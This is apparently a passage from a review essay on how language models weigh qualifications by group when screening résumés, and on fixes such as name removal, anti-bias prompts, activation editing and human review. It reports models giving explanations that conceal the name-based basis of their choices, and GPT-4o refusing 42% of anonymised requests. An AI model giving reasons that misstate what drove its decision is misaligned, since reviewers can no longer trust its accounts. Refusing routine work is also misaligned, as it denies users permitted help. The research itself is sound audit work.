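Whether a qualification appears to count more for one group than another can also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a degree raises one group's selection rate from 10% to 20% and another's from 40% to 60%. The degree counts twice as much for the second group in percentage points, but equally for both in log odds, where each increase is about 0.81.

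A low score for one combination of attributes also doesn't show that a qualification counted differently for different groups. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models rate applicants for loans, flats and a job as an operations manager. In the hiring test, White men without a degree averaged 92.71 out of 100, and Black women with one averaged 3.66 points more. On average, the models favoured women by 0.37 points, Black applicants by 1.14 and degree holders by 2.13. Half of the profiles had each attribute, so if these effects simply add up, the score for White men without degrees should be the overall mean of 94.68 minus half of each effect. That gives 92.86, only 0.15 points above their actual score.

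Chupilkin does not report whether a degree adds more for some groups than for others. The hiring scores would also be poorly suited to testing this, because 14% of them were exactly 100, and a degree can't add much for a group already near the maximum.

### Statistical discrimination

Statistical discrimination is a standard explanation in economics for why a reader might draw different conclusions from the same résumé. A decision-maker who can't observe someone's ability uses group membership as a clue to it, which requires no dislike of the group. The idea goes back to Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, and Aigner and Cain (1977) worked out its implications in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*.

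The employer's best guess is a weighted average of the group's average ability and the applicant's own signal, where the signal's weight is its reliability *r*. The guess can therefore differ between groups because the employer assumes different averages or different reliabilities. The following example compares group A, which has an average of 50 and a reliability of 0.5, with two versions of group B.

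| Group | Best guess, signal of 30 | Best guess, signal of 50 | Best guess, signal of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: average 50, reliability 0.5 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| B with a lower average: 40, reliability 0.5 | 35 | 45 | 55 |
| B with noisier signals: average 50, reliability 0.25 | 45 | 50 | 55 |

Both versions of B turn a signal of 70 into a guess of 55, so an audit can't distinguish them using only strong résumés, but it can if it includes weak ones. When B's assumed average is lower, B is 5 points behind at every signal level, and the gap shrinks as signals become more reliable (to 1 point when *r* is 0.9). When B's signals are noisier, its guesses are lower for strong résumés and higher for weak ones, which is a differential return.

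In the noisier case the two groups get the same average guess, but members of B are still at a disadvantage if the employer only wants people at the top. Suppose the employer interviews anyone with a best guess of at least 58. An applicant from A needs a signal of 66 and one from B needs 82. If ability and noise follow bell curves, about 13% of A and 5.5% of B get interviews, although ability is distributed identically in both groups. Aigner and Cain describe a version of this problem, and it seems especially relevant to résumé screening, which usually rejects most applicants.

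Aigner and Cain do not call it economic discrimination when an employer pays people their expected productivity, but individuals can still lose out. The employer's best guess for someone from A with a true ability of 60 will be 55 on average, while the guess for an equally able person from the version of B with the lower average will be 50. The lower guess may be correct on average for people with that signal in that group, but it is 10 points too low for this person.

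Weighting the same qualification differently by group may also create the differences that the weighting is based on. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a 1983 model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz in which employers find one group's signals noisier and so give them less weight. Members of that group then have less reason to invest in skills, and end up earning less on average even though both groups started with the same ability.

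Theory alone does not determine whose signals are more reliable. Phelps assumed that test scores are more reliable for Black workers than for White workers. Aigner and Cain found this implausible because the main American college admissions test predicted grades less well for Black students than for White students, and because additional schooling or experience raised Black workers' pay less than White workers' pay.

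### Accurate and inaccurate beliefs

The theory usually assumes that employers are right about the groups. Aigner and Cain defend this assumption by arguing that an employer who misjudges a group will overpay some workers, miss others and lose out to competitors.

Bohren, Haggag and colleagues argue in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2019) that mistaken beliefs are common and can last, since decision-makers often get little feedback. An employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. A language model probably gets even less feedback, because a bad hire doesn't change the model unless someone uses the result to train it.

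Bohren and colleagues reviewed almost three decades of economics papers on discrimination and found that fewer than 7% allowed for inaccurate beliefs in their analysis. They then ran an experiment to show how ignoring such beliefs can lead to mistakes. Some participants answered questions. Others, acting as employers, saw their profiles and stated the most they would pay to hire each one. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, and women less than men.

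The Americans had done just as well as the Indians, but when Bohren and colleagues asked the employers what they expected, the employers wrongly predicted that the Americans would do much worse. A researcher who had instead assumed that the employers' beliefs were accurate would have to conclude that they disliked hiring Americans. After learning each group's true average, the employers adjusted their offers toward correcting the mistake.

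A matched-résumé audit can't identify the cause of a gap, because the same gap can come from dislike, an accurate belief, a mistaken belief or a mixture. Data on how people performed can sometimes rule out an accurate belief as the cause, but to separate dislike from a mistaken belief, researchers also need to know what the decision-maker believes.

An employer's belief can be accurate and still arbitrary. In Spence's example from the first section, employers who set any education threshold between 1 and 2 will see their beliefs confirmed. They could therefore demand 1.2 units from one group and 1.8 from another, and be right about both. A more productive worker would keep 1.4 after the cost of education in the first group but only 1.1 in the second, although the groups are identical. Aigner and Cain doubt that this would last, because able workers in the second group could offer to accept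 slightly lower pay in return for a lower threshold.

### One model's standards for freelancers

Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether the same qualification affected scores differently for different groups. In their experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored freelance developers in France from 0 to 10. Women's names and Arabic men's names had almost no effect on the average score (+0.002 and +0.001 points), but the interactions between names and qualifications were less uniform.

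Women with an ideal profile scored the same as men. When a profile fell short, the model penalised women less than men for missing experience, for having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's, and for charging too much. It penalised women more than men for charging less than the client offered and for coming from a different industry.

The paper gives more numbers for men with Arabic names. The middle column shows the usual penalty, and the right-hand column shows how an Arabic-named man's score differs.

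| Profile | Usual penalty | Difference for Arabic-named men |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal in every respect | None | −0.026 |
| One year of experience instead of five | −2.25 | +0.071 |
| Distant skills | −0.7 | +0.019 |
| Prefers remote work for an on-site job | −0.5 | +0.029 |
| Charges €100 below the target | About −0.5 | +0.033 |
| Five projects but no platform badge | About −0.3 | −0.039 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 | −0.068 |

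The −0.026 applies to every Arabic-named man, and the other differences are added to it. An Arabic-named man with one year of experience but an otherwise ideal profile scores 0.045 points more than a European man with the same profile (−0.026 + 0.071). One with five years of experience but no reputation scores 0.094 points less. Neither difference is visible in the average, as was the case for Mark and Maria.

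The paper's summary is more one-sided than these results. It concludes that penalties are more severe for minority candidates with weaker signals, and gives lower reputation and a partial skill match as examples. The reputation result fits that conclusion, but the model was more lenient towards Arabic-named men on experience, working arrangements and distant skills. The group it penalised more for a skill mismatch was freelancers with only a bachelor's degree, by about 0.015 points.

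Those freelancers also lost less for missing experience (by 0.066 points), much as women and Arabic-named men did. The leniency on experience may therefore have little to do with ethnicity or gender as such.

All of these differences are small. The largest in the table is 0.071 points, and scores had a standard deviation of 1.3. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups, which seems too strong for adjustments that mostly change a penalty by 3% to 13%. They also tested many interactions, and their measure of uncertainty relies on so few project briefs (16) that some results may look more certain than they are.

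Women and Arabic-named men received slightly lower scores when the work was remote. Among web content writers, women scored significantly lower on average and Arabic-named men slightly higher, so the near-zero average gap among developers did not extend to this second occupation.

### Larger returns to general skills

Wang and colleagues had far more data, from 20 finished models choosing between pairs of applicants for American jobs. The table shows, in log odds, how much each qualification helps a White man without a disability and how much more or less it helps someone in another group.

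| Qualification | White man without a disability | Extra for women | Extra for Black applicants | Extra for disabled applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General skills, one standard deviation | 0.192 | +0.129 | +0.118 | +0.138 |
| One year of experience | 0.513 | +0.021 | +0.009 | −0.008 |
| One year of education | 0.115 | +0.006 | No clear difference | +0.006 (borderline) |
| GPA, one standard deviation | 0.469 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
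| Technology skills, against none | 0.467 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Better general skills count for about 60% to 70% more when the applicant is a woman, Black or disabled. Compared with the comparison group, a year of experience helps women and Black applicants slightly more and disabled applicants slightly less. These experience differences are statistically clear but are only 2% to 4% of the weight given to a year of experience.

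The same regression gives main effects of −0.008 for women, +0.026 for Black applicants and −0.128 for disabled applicants. As with *b* in the opening example, these figures describe an applicant whose other values are all zero. Zero means average for grades and general skills, because the researchers standardised them, but it means no years at all for education and experience, and nobody in the experiment had zero years of education. The figures therefore don't show that the advantage for women had vanished or that the disability penalty had doubled.

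A realistic comparison has to add the interactions back in. The next table uses the published coefficients to do this for applicants with a bachelor's degree (counted as 16 years of education), five years of experience, average grades and no technology skills. It gives their chance of being picked over an otherwise identical applicant from the comparison group.

| General skills of both applicants | Woman against man | Black against White | Disabled against not disabled |
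|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 51% | 50% | 45% |
| Average | 55% | 53% | 48% |
| One standard deviation above average | 58% | 56% | 51% |

The disability penalty is concentrated among applicants with weaker skills and seems to disappear among those with stronger ones. These figures are rough because each is a sum of several estimates, each with its own error, and the 51% could easily be 50%. But a single average penalty of 6% poorly describes what disabled applicants face.

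The experience terms could also reflect differences between occupations. The researchers drew both applicants' experience from the distribution for the occupation, so two applicants for the same job tend to have similar amounts. If models favour women more in occupations with long careers, the experience term for women will be positive even if an extra year counts the same for both sexes within every occupation. The models did favour women more in better-paid occupations, so this may explain part of the 0.021.

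If the researchers standardised skills across all occupations at once, the skills terms have the same weakness. That weakness probably doesn't explain most of the skills terms, because the advantage for women rose by only 0.023 for each standard deviation of log wages, much less than 0.129, and the disability penalty did not clearly vary with wages.

### Applicants without experience

The models heavily penalised all applicants who had never worked, whose résumés also gave no evidence of general skills. The penalty was larger by 0.040 in log odds for women and by 0.050 for disabled applicants.

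Wang and colleagues write that all three groups face an extra penalty. Across all 20 finished models, however, the figure for Black applicants is 0.019 with a standard error of 0.018, which is indistinguishable from zero. It is significant only in the ten matched pairs of base and finished models, where post-training added a penalty of 0.054.

A group can receive an extra penalty for lacking experience and still be ahead. Women had an advantage of 0.136 over men when both had experience and 0.096 when neither did. For Black applicants, the advantage fell from 0.094 with experience to 0.075 without it. Disabled applicants were the only one of the three groups to be behind equally inexperienced rivals, and their penalty grew from 0.072 with experience to 0.121 without it.

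This result seems to conflict with the freelancer experiment, where the model was more lenient towards women and Arabic-named men who lacked experience. The two experiments differ in almost everything, including the models, the country and the form of answer. The inexperienced freelancers also had one year of work and a visible list of skills, whereas the American applicants' résumés had no work section.

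### What post-training changed

Wang and colleagues report that post-training increased the extra return to general skills for all three groups. In the matched pairs, it rose from 0.031 to 0.112 for women, from 0.021 to 0.108 for Black applicants and from 0.045 to 0.125 for disabled applicants.

But post-training also made the models less random, which enlarges every weight. The value of general skills to a White man without a disability rose from 0.036 to 0.171. Dividing the extra return by that value removes the effect of randomness:

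| Extra return to general skills, relative to a White man without a disability | Base models | Finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 86% | 66% |
| Black applicants | 58% | 63% |
| Disabled applicants | 124% | 73% |

The base-model percentages are imprecise, but nothing here suggests that post-training made the relative differences larger. Apparently, the models already gave extra weight to these groups' skills before post-training, and skills affected their decisions much more afterward.

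The results for experience were different. In the base models, a year of experience did not clearly count for more or less for any group. In the finished models of the matched pairs, it counted for about 6% more for women and 3% more for Black applicants. The difference for women is probably larger than a general fall in randomness would produce, though the caveat about occupations with long careers also applies here.

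For applicants with no experience, post-training added penalties of 0.067 for women, 0.054 for Black applicants and 0.072 for disabled applicants. Each increase is significant. Post-training also raised the general penalty for having no experience from 0.70 to 2.58. The group penalties in the base models were close to zero, but they were measured too imprecisely to tell whether they grew by the same factor as the general penalty.

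Wang and colleagues also combine these results to explain why post-training helped disabled applicants least. They calculate that the larger returns to qualifications are worth 0.140 to a woman with average qualifications, 0.061 to a Black applicant and 0.037 to a disabled one. This calculation is hard to interpret. General skills have the biggest differential return, but they average zero after standardisation and so add nothing to the total. The total comes mostly from multiplying small differences per year by all of an applicant's years of education and experience, and about half of the figure for women depends on an education term that is only borderline significant. The same data would have given different totals if the researchers had counted education from the end of high school.

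### Which explanation fits

Wang and colleagues say that the models' behaviour is consistent with statistical discrimination. The results for disability fit this explanation best. The finished models penalised disabled people roughly as it would predict, most when evidence was missing or weak and least when skills were strong. A reader who assumes that disabled people are less able on average, but who trusts a good record, would do the same.

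The other groups fit less well. Without a work history, an employer relies more on the group average. If the models treated women or Black applicants as having a lower average, those applicants should fall behind equally inexperienced men or White applicants, but they stayed ahead. The larger return to general skills would mean that the models treat skills as a more reliable signal for women, Black people and disabled people. Phelps made the same assumption, which Aigner and Cain found implausible. If the models did this because they treated ability as more variable in these groups, grades and technology skills should also count for more, but they don't.

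A model may also have learned to compensate for assumed disadvantage, since someone who had to overcome more obstacles to build the same skills may be more able than the résumé suggests. This would explain the larger return to skills for all three groups and Gemini's leniency on experience. It would not explain why inexperienced women lose some of their advantage, or why Gemini was harsher on Arabic-named men with no reputation.

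Compensation is also hard to separate from statistical discrimination, even in principle, because both would produce the same choices. If the model gives extra credit because it predicts better performance from group membership, that is statistical discrimination in the group's favour. But post-training that rewarded answers that help disadvantaged people could lead to the same extra credit without any prediction about ability.

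These experiments can't show whether the different treatment was justified. They recorded the models' choices and scores but not how well the models predicted each applicant would perform. The applicants were also fictitious, so nobody can check whether a disabled applicant with weak skills would have done worse in the job than a similar applicant without a disability. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' inferences are accurate.

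Bohren and colleagues' methods suggest two tests. Researchers could tell a model that two groups perform equally well in a job and see whether the difference in how it values the same qualification shrinks, as the human employers' wage gaps did. If the difference remained, the model would probably not be relying on a belief about average performance, though it might have ignored the information. They could also provide more evidence of the same kind, such as ten client reviews instead of two. If the model uses group membership to make up for missing evidence, group membership should matter less as reviews accumulate, whereas a preference for or against the group should remain.

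## Ways to keep identity out of the decision, and how well they work

A model can treat equally qualified applicants differently by group only if something in the application reveals the group. An employer can delete these identity cues before the model reads the résumé, or tell the model to ignore them. Someone with access to the model's internals can try to stop it from using the cues. The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged and have a person review its recommendations.

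### Removing names

Removing the name works when the name is the only cue. In the Japanese experiment by Hoffstedde and colleagues, résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher than those with men's names. The gap almost disappeared when a filter replaced every name with a placeholder, as expected, because the male and female versions were then identical. GPT-4o unexpectedly refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, so the result covers only the other four models.

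Real résumés contain other cues to identity. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested some of them in Singapore in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They collected 100 real job descriptions from 20 occupations, leaving out any that required a particular language or ethnicity, and had a language model write one nameless résumé for each. They then made 40 versions of every résumé by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that was deliberately stereotypical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. One version for a Chinese man, for example, listed English and Mandarin, membership of a robotics club and building his own PCs. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged the 4,100 résumés, including the originals.

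When asked, models easily identified the groups, scoring at least 0.925 for ethnicity and 0.911 for gender on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the languages alone, but relied on activities, volunteering and hobbies for gender. The researchers always removed the languages last, so this doesn't show that deleting them would hide ethnicity. Volunteering at a mosque would probably still reveal it.

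In one test, each model compared the original résumé, which had no interests section, with every version that had one, and could declare a tie. With a tie counted as half a win, the Chinese versions won 63% of the time on average across all jobs and models, the Caucasian versions 60%, the Malay 59% and the Indian 58%. All four won more than half the time, so listing any interests mattered more than which group they suggested. An employer who deletes the section from every résumé removes both effects.

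When the models instead scored each résumé from 1 to 100, the male versions ranked above the female ones in all four ethnic groups. Most recent audits that varied names found that models favoured women. A model may favour women when it sees a woman's name and still give more credit for robotics than for baking, much as gendered descriptions affected salary estimates more than names did in the experiment by Keita and colleagues. Removing names could then remove the advantage women get from their names but not the disadvantage they get from details such as baking.

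Robotics may be relevant to some jobs, so Tan and colleagues also ran a test in which only the line listing languages differed. The Chinese version won most often in all four of the smaller models they tested. The gap between the most and least successful groups ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 for GPT-5-mini. The number of languages can't explain these results, since the Caucasian versions listed three and most of the others listed two.

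The languages may be relevant to some of the jobs, although Tan and colleagues treat them as irrelevant because no job description asked for one. About three-quarters of Singapore's population is Chinese, so Mandarin may well help a waiter or a customer service manager even if the advertisement doesn't mention it. GPT-5-mini also gave every group a large advantage over a résumé with no language line, with win rates ranging from 76% to 89% (the Chinese version), which looks like credit for a skill. The researchers point out that in the main test the Chinese versions did best in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations, but those categories don't separate jobs by how useful a language is. The gap was also largest in the mixed category, which includes waiters and customer service managers. It would be more informative to compare jobs that involve a lot of public contact to jobs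 that involve little.

A language can also be both a skill and an identity cue. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found that better Spanish raised applicants' interview rate with the model QwQ-32B by 4 percentage points, usually without any mention of Spanish in the model's reasoning. An employer can avoid much of the problem by deciding in advance which languages a job needs and deleting the others from résumés.

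If anonymisation removed every cue to group identity, it would eliminate differential returns as well as average gaps, because a model can't apply different weights to groups it can't tell apart. It would not change the weights themselves, so the model would still heavily penalise someone for years of experience lost to illness.

### Telling the model to be fair

Adding an anti-bias instruction to the prompt is the easiest remedy, and it works in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this but also showed that the remedy fails easily. They gave models 111 real IT résumés under names that suggested Black or White men or women. Every prompt contained one of four instructions, ranging from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring. One explicitly prohibited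 discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups as well as against them. With a short, generic prompt, the race and gender gaps were close to zero.

The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's race gap grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta. Across all the tests, the largest difference in interview rates was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points under some individual instructions. These gaps consistently favoured Black and female applicants. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

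Part of this growth may come from the lower acceptance rate. Mistral Small accepted about 87% of applicants with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one. If the preference had the same strength in log odds under both prompts, a 2-point gap at 87% would become a gap of roughly 4 points at 40%. The added context seems to have strengthened the preference itself, which would account for the remaining 7 points.

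Asking models for reasons does not reliably fix the bias either. When the prompt described Meta, the race gap disappeared if the three commercial models explained themselves briefly before answering, but it returned when the prompt added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. In Tan and colleagues' head-to-head comparisons, asking for an explanation narrowed the gap between groups in nine models and widened it in the other nine.

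The models' explanations also didn't reveal the bias. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés depended on the name and pronouns, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It accepted one applicant under the name Tamika Williams, giving the reason that skills from a government and military career were transferable, and rejected the same applicant under the name Todd Baker, partly on the grounds that his experience was mainly in government and the military. Arcuschin and colleagues found similar preferences in seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast, using résumés from the same collection. The models favoured women and Black applicants by about 3 to 5 points and seldom cited gender or race as a reason.

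Hoffstedde and colleagues also tested an instruction, using a prompt that already named a company, an industry and a role. They told the models to disregard the applicant's name and gender, and not to infer gender from the name. The advantage for women fell only from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Some recent models may have little bias to correct. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear race or gender gap in the audit by Gao and colleagues. But Karvonen and Marks's results mean that a model with no gap under one prompt may have one under another, so an employer should test the exact prompt it uses. These studies also measured only average gaps, so they don't show whether an instruction changes differential returns.

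### Changing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop models from using race and gender at all, by editing their activations, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model. They used short invented scenarios about Black and White people to find a race direction, much as Fuentes and Mueller found one for expertise. They rescaled this direction so that the most variable numbers would not dominate, and gave it a length of 1. An activation's position along the direction indicates which group the model associates with the text.

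While the model processes a résumé, the software moves every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

new activation = old activation − (position − midpoint) × direction

Suppose the White scenarios average 3 along the race direction and the Black ones average 1, so the midpoint is 2. An activation at 2.8 moves down by 0.8 and one at 1.1 moves up by 0.9, so both end up at 2. The parts of each activation unrelated to the race direction don't change. The software does the same for gender, and makes both adjustments for every piece of text at every layer of the model. A cruder version that sets the position to zero instead of the midpoint severely impaired the Gemma 3 models.

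The edit requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers could test it only on open models. In all four, it reduced the gaps that remained after the anti-bias instructions, usually to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5.

The edit also helped when the résumés had no names. When the researchers added membership of a college's alumni technology network to these résumés, the models favoured members from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit greatly reduced this preference, although the race direction came from different texts that signalled race more directly. This suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race, not just to the colleges' reputations.

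The side effects varied. The table shows each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of applicants it accepted with the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
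| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma 3 12B's average rate. Even if its race and gender gaps had both been 12 points, raising everyone to the most favoured group's rate would have increased the average by only 12 points. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general. The researchers report no test of whether the edited models still preferred better-qualified applicants, which matters more to an employer than MMLU scores.

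The edit covers only groups for which someone has found a direction, here Black and White people, and men and women. It does not specifically address disability or age. In principle it should reduce differential returns, as full anonymisation would, but Karvonen and Marks measured only overall gaps.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full test on newer models. Fuentes and Mueller adapted the same hiring task in 2026, but they used small, older models and did not try to remove race or gender. Karvonen and Marks cite a less successful earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, whose edit roughly halved racial bias in two small models but generalised poorly to other prompts.

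*Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tested this kind of edit outside hiring, on language models that recommend items to users. Editing the five most gender-sensitive layers of two Qwen models reduced an internal measure of bias by a factor of three to eight, but made the recommendations more biased. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, which might explain their better results, but a change in the activations is still not enough to show that decisions have become fairer.

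### Human review

Many employers keep a person in charge of the final choice, and some laws require human oversight. Whether reviewers correct a model's bias depends on how much they defer to the model. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 online participants in the United States, who made 1,526 usable shortlists for 16 occupations.

For each shortlist, participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants. Two were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good résumés. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any shortlist that included him, so every remaining shortlist favoured one racial group over the other. Participants made one shortlist without help and three more with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had in fact set these to be neutral, moderately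 biased or severely biased. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more White applicants than non-White ones.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Recommend only White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour non-White applicants | 25% | 23% |
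| Recommend only non-White applicants | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed the recommendations closely, whichever group the system favoured. For high-status jobs, the moderate recommendations favoured White applicants about 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. Participants' hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor were about 45 points less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs when the system recommended only non-White ones.

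This doesn't show that reviewers would follow a model into choosing a worse applicant. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so following the recommendation was a reasonable way to break the tie, and the system never recommended the unqualified one. The biases were also large. Even the moderate level was based on embedding models like those in Wilson and Caliskan's earlier study, which favored White names by far more than the few points found in most recent audits. Participants roughly matched the recommendations without exaggerating them, so a small bias in the model would probably produce a small one in the shortlist, and there is little sign that reviewers would remove it.

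Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing. This test uses reaction times to measure how strongly someone associates, for example, White people with high status. Employers often use it in bias training. Taking it first seemed to raise the selection of applicants who did not fit the stereotype by about 13 points. The evidence is weak because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, although the overall pattern was.

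Having reviewers make their own choice before they see the model's might help more, since participants without recommendations chose White and non-White applicants at similar rates. The experiment did not test this approach, which would lose much of the time the model saves. Reviewers also can't choose applicants the model has already filtered out.

A reviewer would find differential returns especially hard to notice, because each recommendation can look sensible on its own. The pattern appears only when someone compares many résumés that vary in both group and qualifications.

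## Whether the same qualifications get the same judgement

A screener is consistent if it gives the same qualifications the same judgement when the order, wording or format changes, and when the employer reruns it with nothing changed. Consistency is different from fairness. A screener that adds a random number to every score is inconsistent but favours no group, while one that deducts five points from every woman's score may be consistent.

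An inconsistent screener's scores are a less reliable measure of ability than the résumé itself, because the inconsistency adds noise to the résumé's signal. In the first section's example, ability and noise each had a variance of 100, so the signal's reliability was 0.5. If a screener's scores equal that signal plus random error with a variance of 50, only 100/250, or 40%, of the variance in the scores reflects ability.

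Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, takes two measures of stability from earlier research on hiring software. Locational stability means that a résumé gets the same score each time, and rank-order stability means that the applicants stay in the same order. An employer with a fixed cut-off needs stable scores, while one who interviews the top five needs a stable order. Webster points out that a gap between groups may reflect instability in the screener rather than bias.

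### Scoring the same résumés again

The simplest test is to score the same CV repeatedly with an identical prompt. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* did this seven times for each of 572 CVs from 11 occupations. It tested two general-purpose language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two "decision models", JEV and Laya, which return probabilities for fixed options without writing text.

| Model | Standard deviation of a CV's score (out of 100) | "Fit" or "not fit" labels that differed from the usual one | Top-five CVs missing from a single run's top five |
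|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.50 | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last column compares each run with the five CVs with the highest average scores in their occupation. GPT-6.1 Sol's runs left out almost one of those five on average, even though its scores look stable. The best CVs often have similar scores, so a change of a point or two can reorder them. Ties for fifth place also contributed, because the two GPT models gave fewer distinct scores. Employers can't always turn this randomness off, because these models accept only the default temperature when they reason before answering.

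Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, also found large differences between models. They had nine models score 500 CVs from 1 to 10, four times each. The average standard deviation of a CV's four scores ranged from 0.04 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.40 for DeepSeek V3.2.

Random variation can look like bias in an audit that runs each résumé only once. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* reports that when a name or a statement of gender, ethnicity or origin was added to a top-five CV, GPT-6 Luna dropped it from the top five in 24.5% to 50% of cases, depending on the cue. When the CVs were rerun unchanged, 29.6% dropped out. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the cues displaced 4% to 15%, less than a rerun did. Neither model's average scores differed significantly between groups. JEV showed some significant differences, of at most 0.37 points, which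 were easier to detect because its scores hardly vary.

### Chance near a cut-off

Random variation in scores can change who makes a shortlist. Suppose an employer shortlists everyone who scores at least 70, and over many runs 20 applicants average 72 and another 20 average 68. Without random variation, the shortlist would contain exactly the first 20.

Suppose the scores vary around those averages in a bell curve, with GPT-6 Luna's standard deviation of 4.11. An applicant who averages 72 misses the cut-off by scoring more than 2 points below their average, which is 2/4.11 = 0.49 standard deviations. This happens about 31% of the time. An applicant who averages 68 is equally likely to score at least 2 points above their average and get in. About six of the better applicants therefore drop out, and six of the weaker ones take their places.

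The shortlist still has about 20 people, so its length doesn't show that some applicants swapped places. If men and women are equally common on both sides of the cut-off, neither group gains on average, but luck decided the outcome for the applicants who swapped. An applicant who averages 80 would miss the cut-off less than 1% of the time, so the harm falls mostly on people close to it. With GPT-6.1 Sol's standard deviation of 1.43, only one or two of the 20 would drop out.

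Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation, which reduces the expected number of swaps from six to about three. But averaging only reduces variation between runs. If a model deducts points for a CV's layout every time, the average will contain the same deduction.

### The order of the résumés

The order in which a model reads résumés can also affect which applicant it prefers. Roy and colleagues showed four models pairs of résumés in both orders. All four picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, those two models picked it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, but this doesn't necessarily follow, because the models could also declare a tie.

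The same tendency appeared in lists of four résumés, tested in all 24 possible orders. Overall, the strongest résumé was the most likely to be ranked first, but its chances were best when it was listed last and got worse the closer it was to the start of the list.

Vohra and Ravikiran found a much smaller effect in the opposite direction. In an audit whose main tests they fixed in advance, they had five models rank four applicants of different quality. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18), equivalent to moving up one place in about one list in nine. This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same outcome. The difference between the two is well within the margin of error, so the order effect is comparable in size but may not be larger.

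The size of the effect probably depends on how similar the applicants are. Roy and colleagues compared edited versions of the same résumé, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran's applicants came from four quality levels, so position probably mattered less. Similarity doesn't explain why the direction of the effect changed. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models also favoured items near the start of a list. An employer therefore can't assume that any position is neutral, or correct for position bias without testing the model.

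Scoring each résumé separately avoids order effects. An employer who needs comparisons can repeat them in several random orders and combine the results. A fixed order is riskier because it can turn an order effect into a difference between groups. This could happen if the software lists applicants alphabetically and some surnames near the start of the alphabet are more common in one ethnic group.

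Forced choices are especially vulnerable to position effects, because a model that must rank identical applications has little else to go on. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore left out a version that didn't allow ties. Wang and colleagues did use forced choices, but randomised the order to allow for this.

### Yes-or-no answers, scores and rubrics

A screener that gives everyone the same answer is consistent, so a test also has to check that the judgement changes when the qualifications do. Roy and colleagues built 210 résumés to test this, starting from 14 Indian job descriptions in information technology, law, healthcare operations, medicine and education. For each job, GPT-5.6 wrote a baseline résumé with the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. The researchers then made 14 edited versions of each baseline by removing one to three required qualifications or adding one to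 three preferred ones.

Fifteen experts agreed with the intended order in about 80% of 186 comparisons, even though the form highlighted the edits. Even experts can disagree about whether an edit makes a résumé better or worse.

Four models judged every résumé 20 times. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which the average answer moved in the expected direction after three edits.

| Model | Three removed: yes or no | Three removed: 1 to 5 | Three removed: 0 to 100 | Three added: yes or no | Three added: 1 to 5 | Three added: 0 to 100 |
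|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
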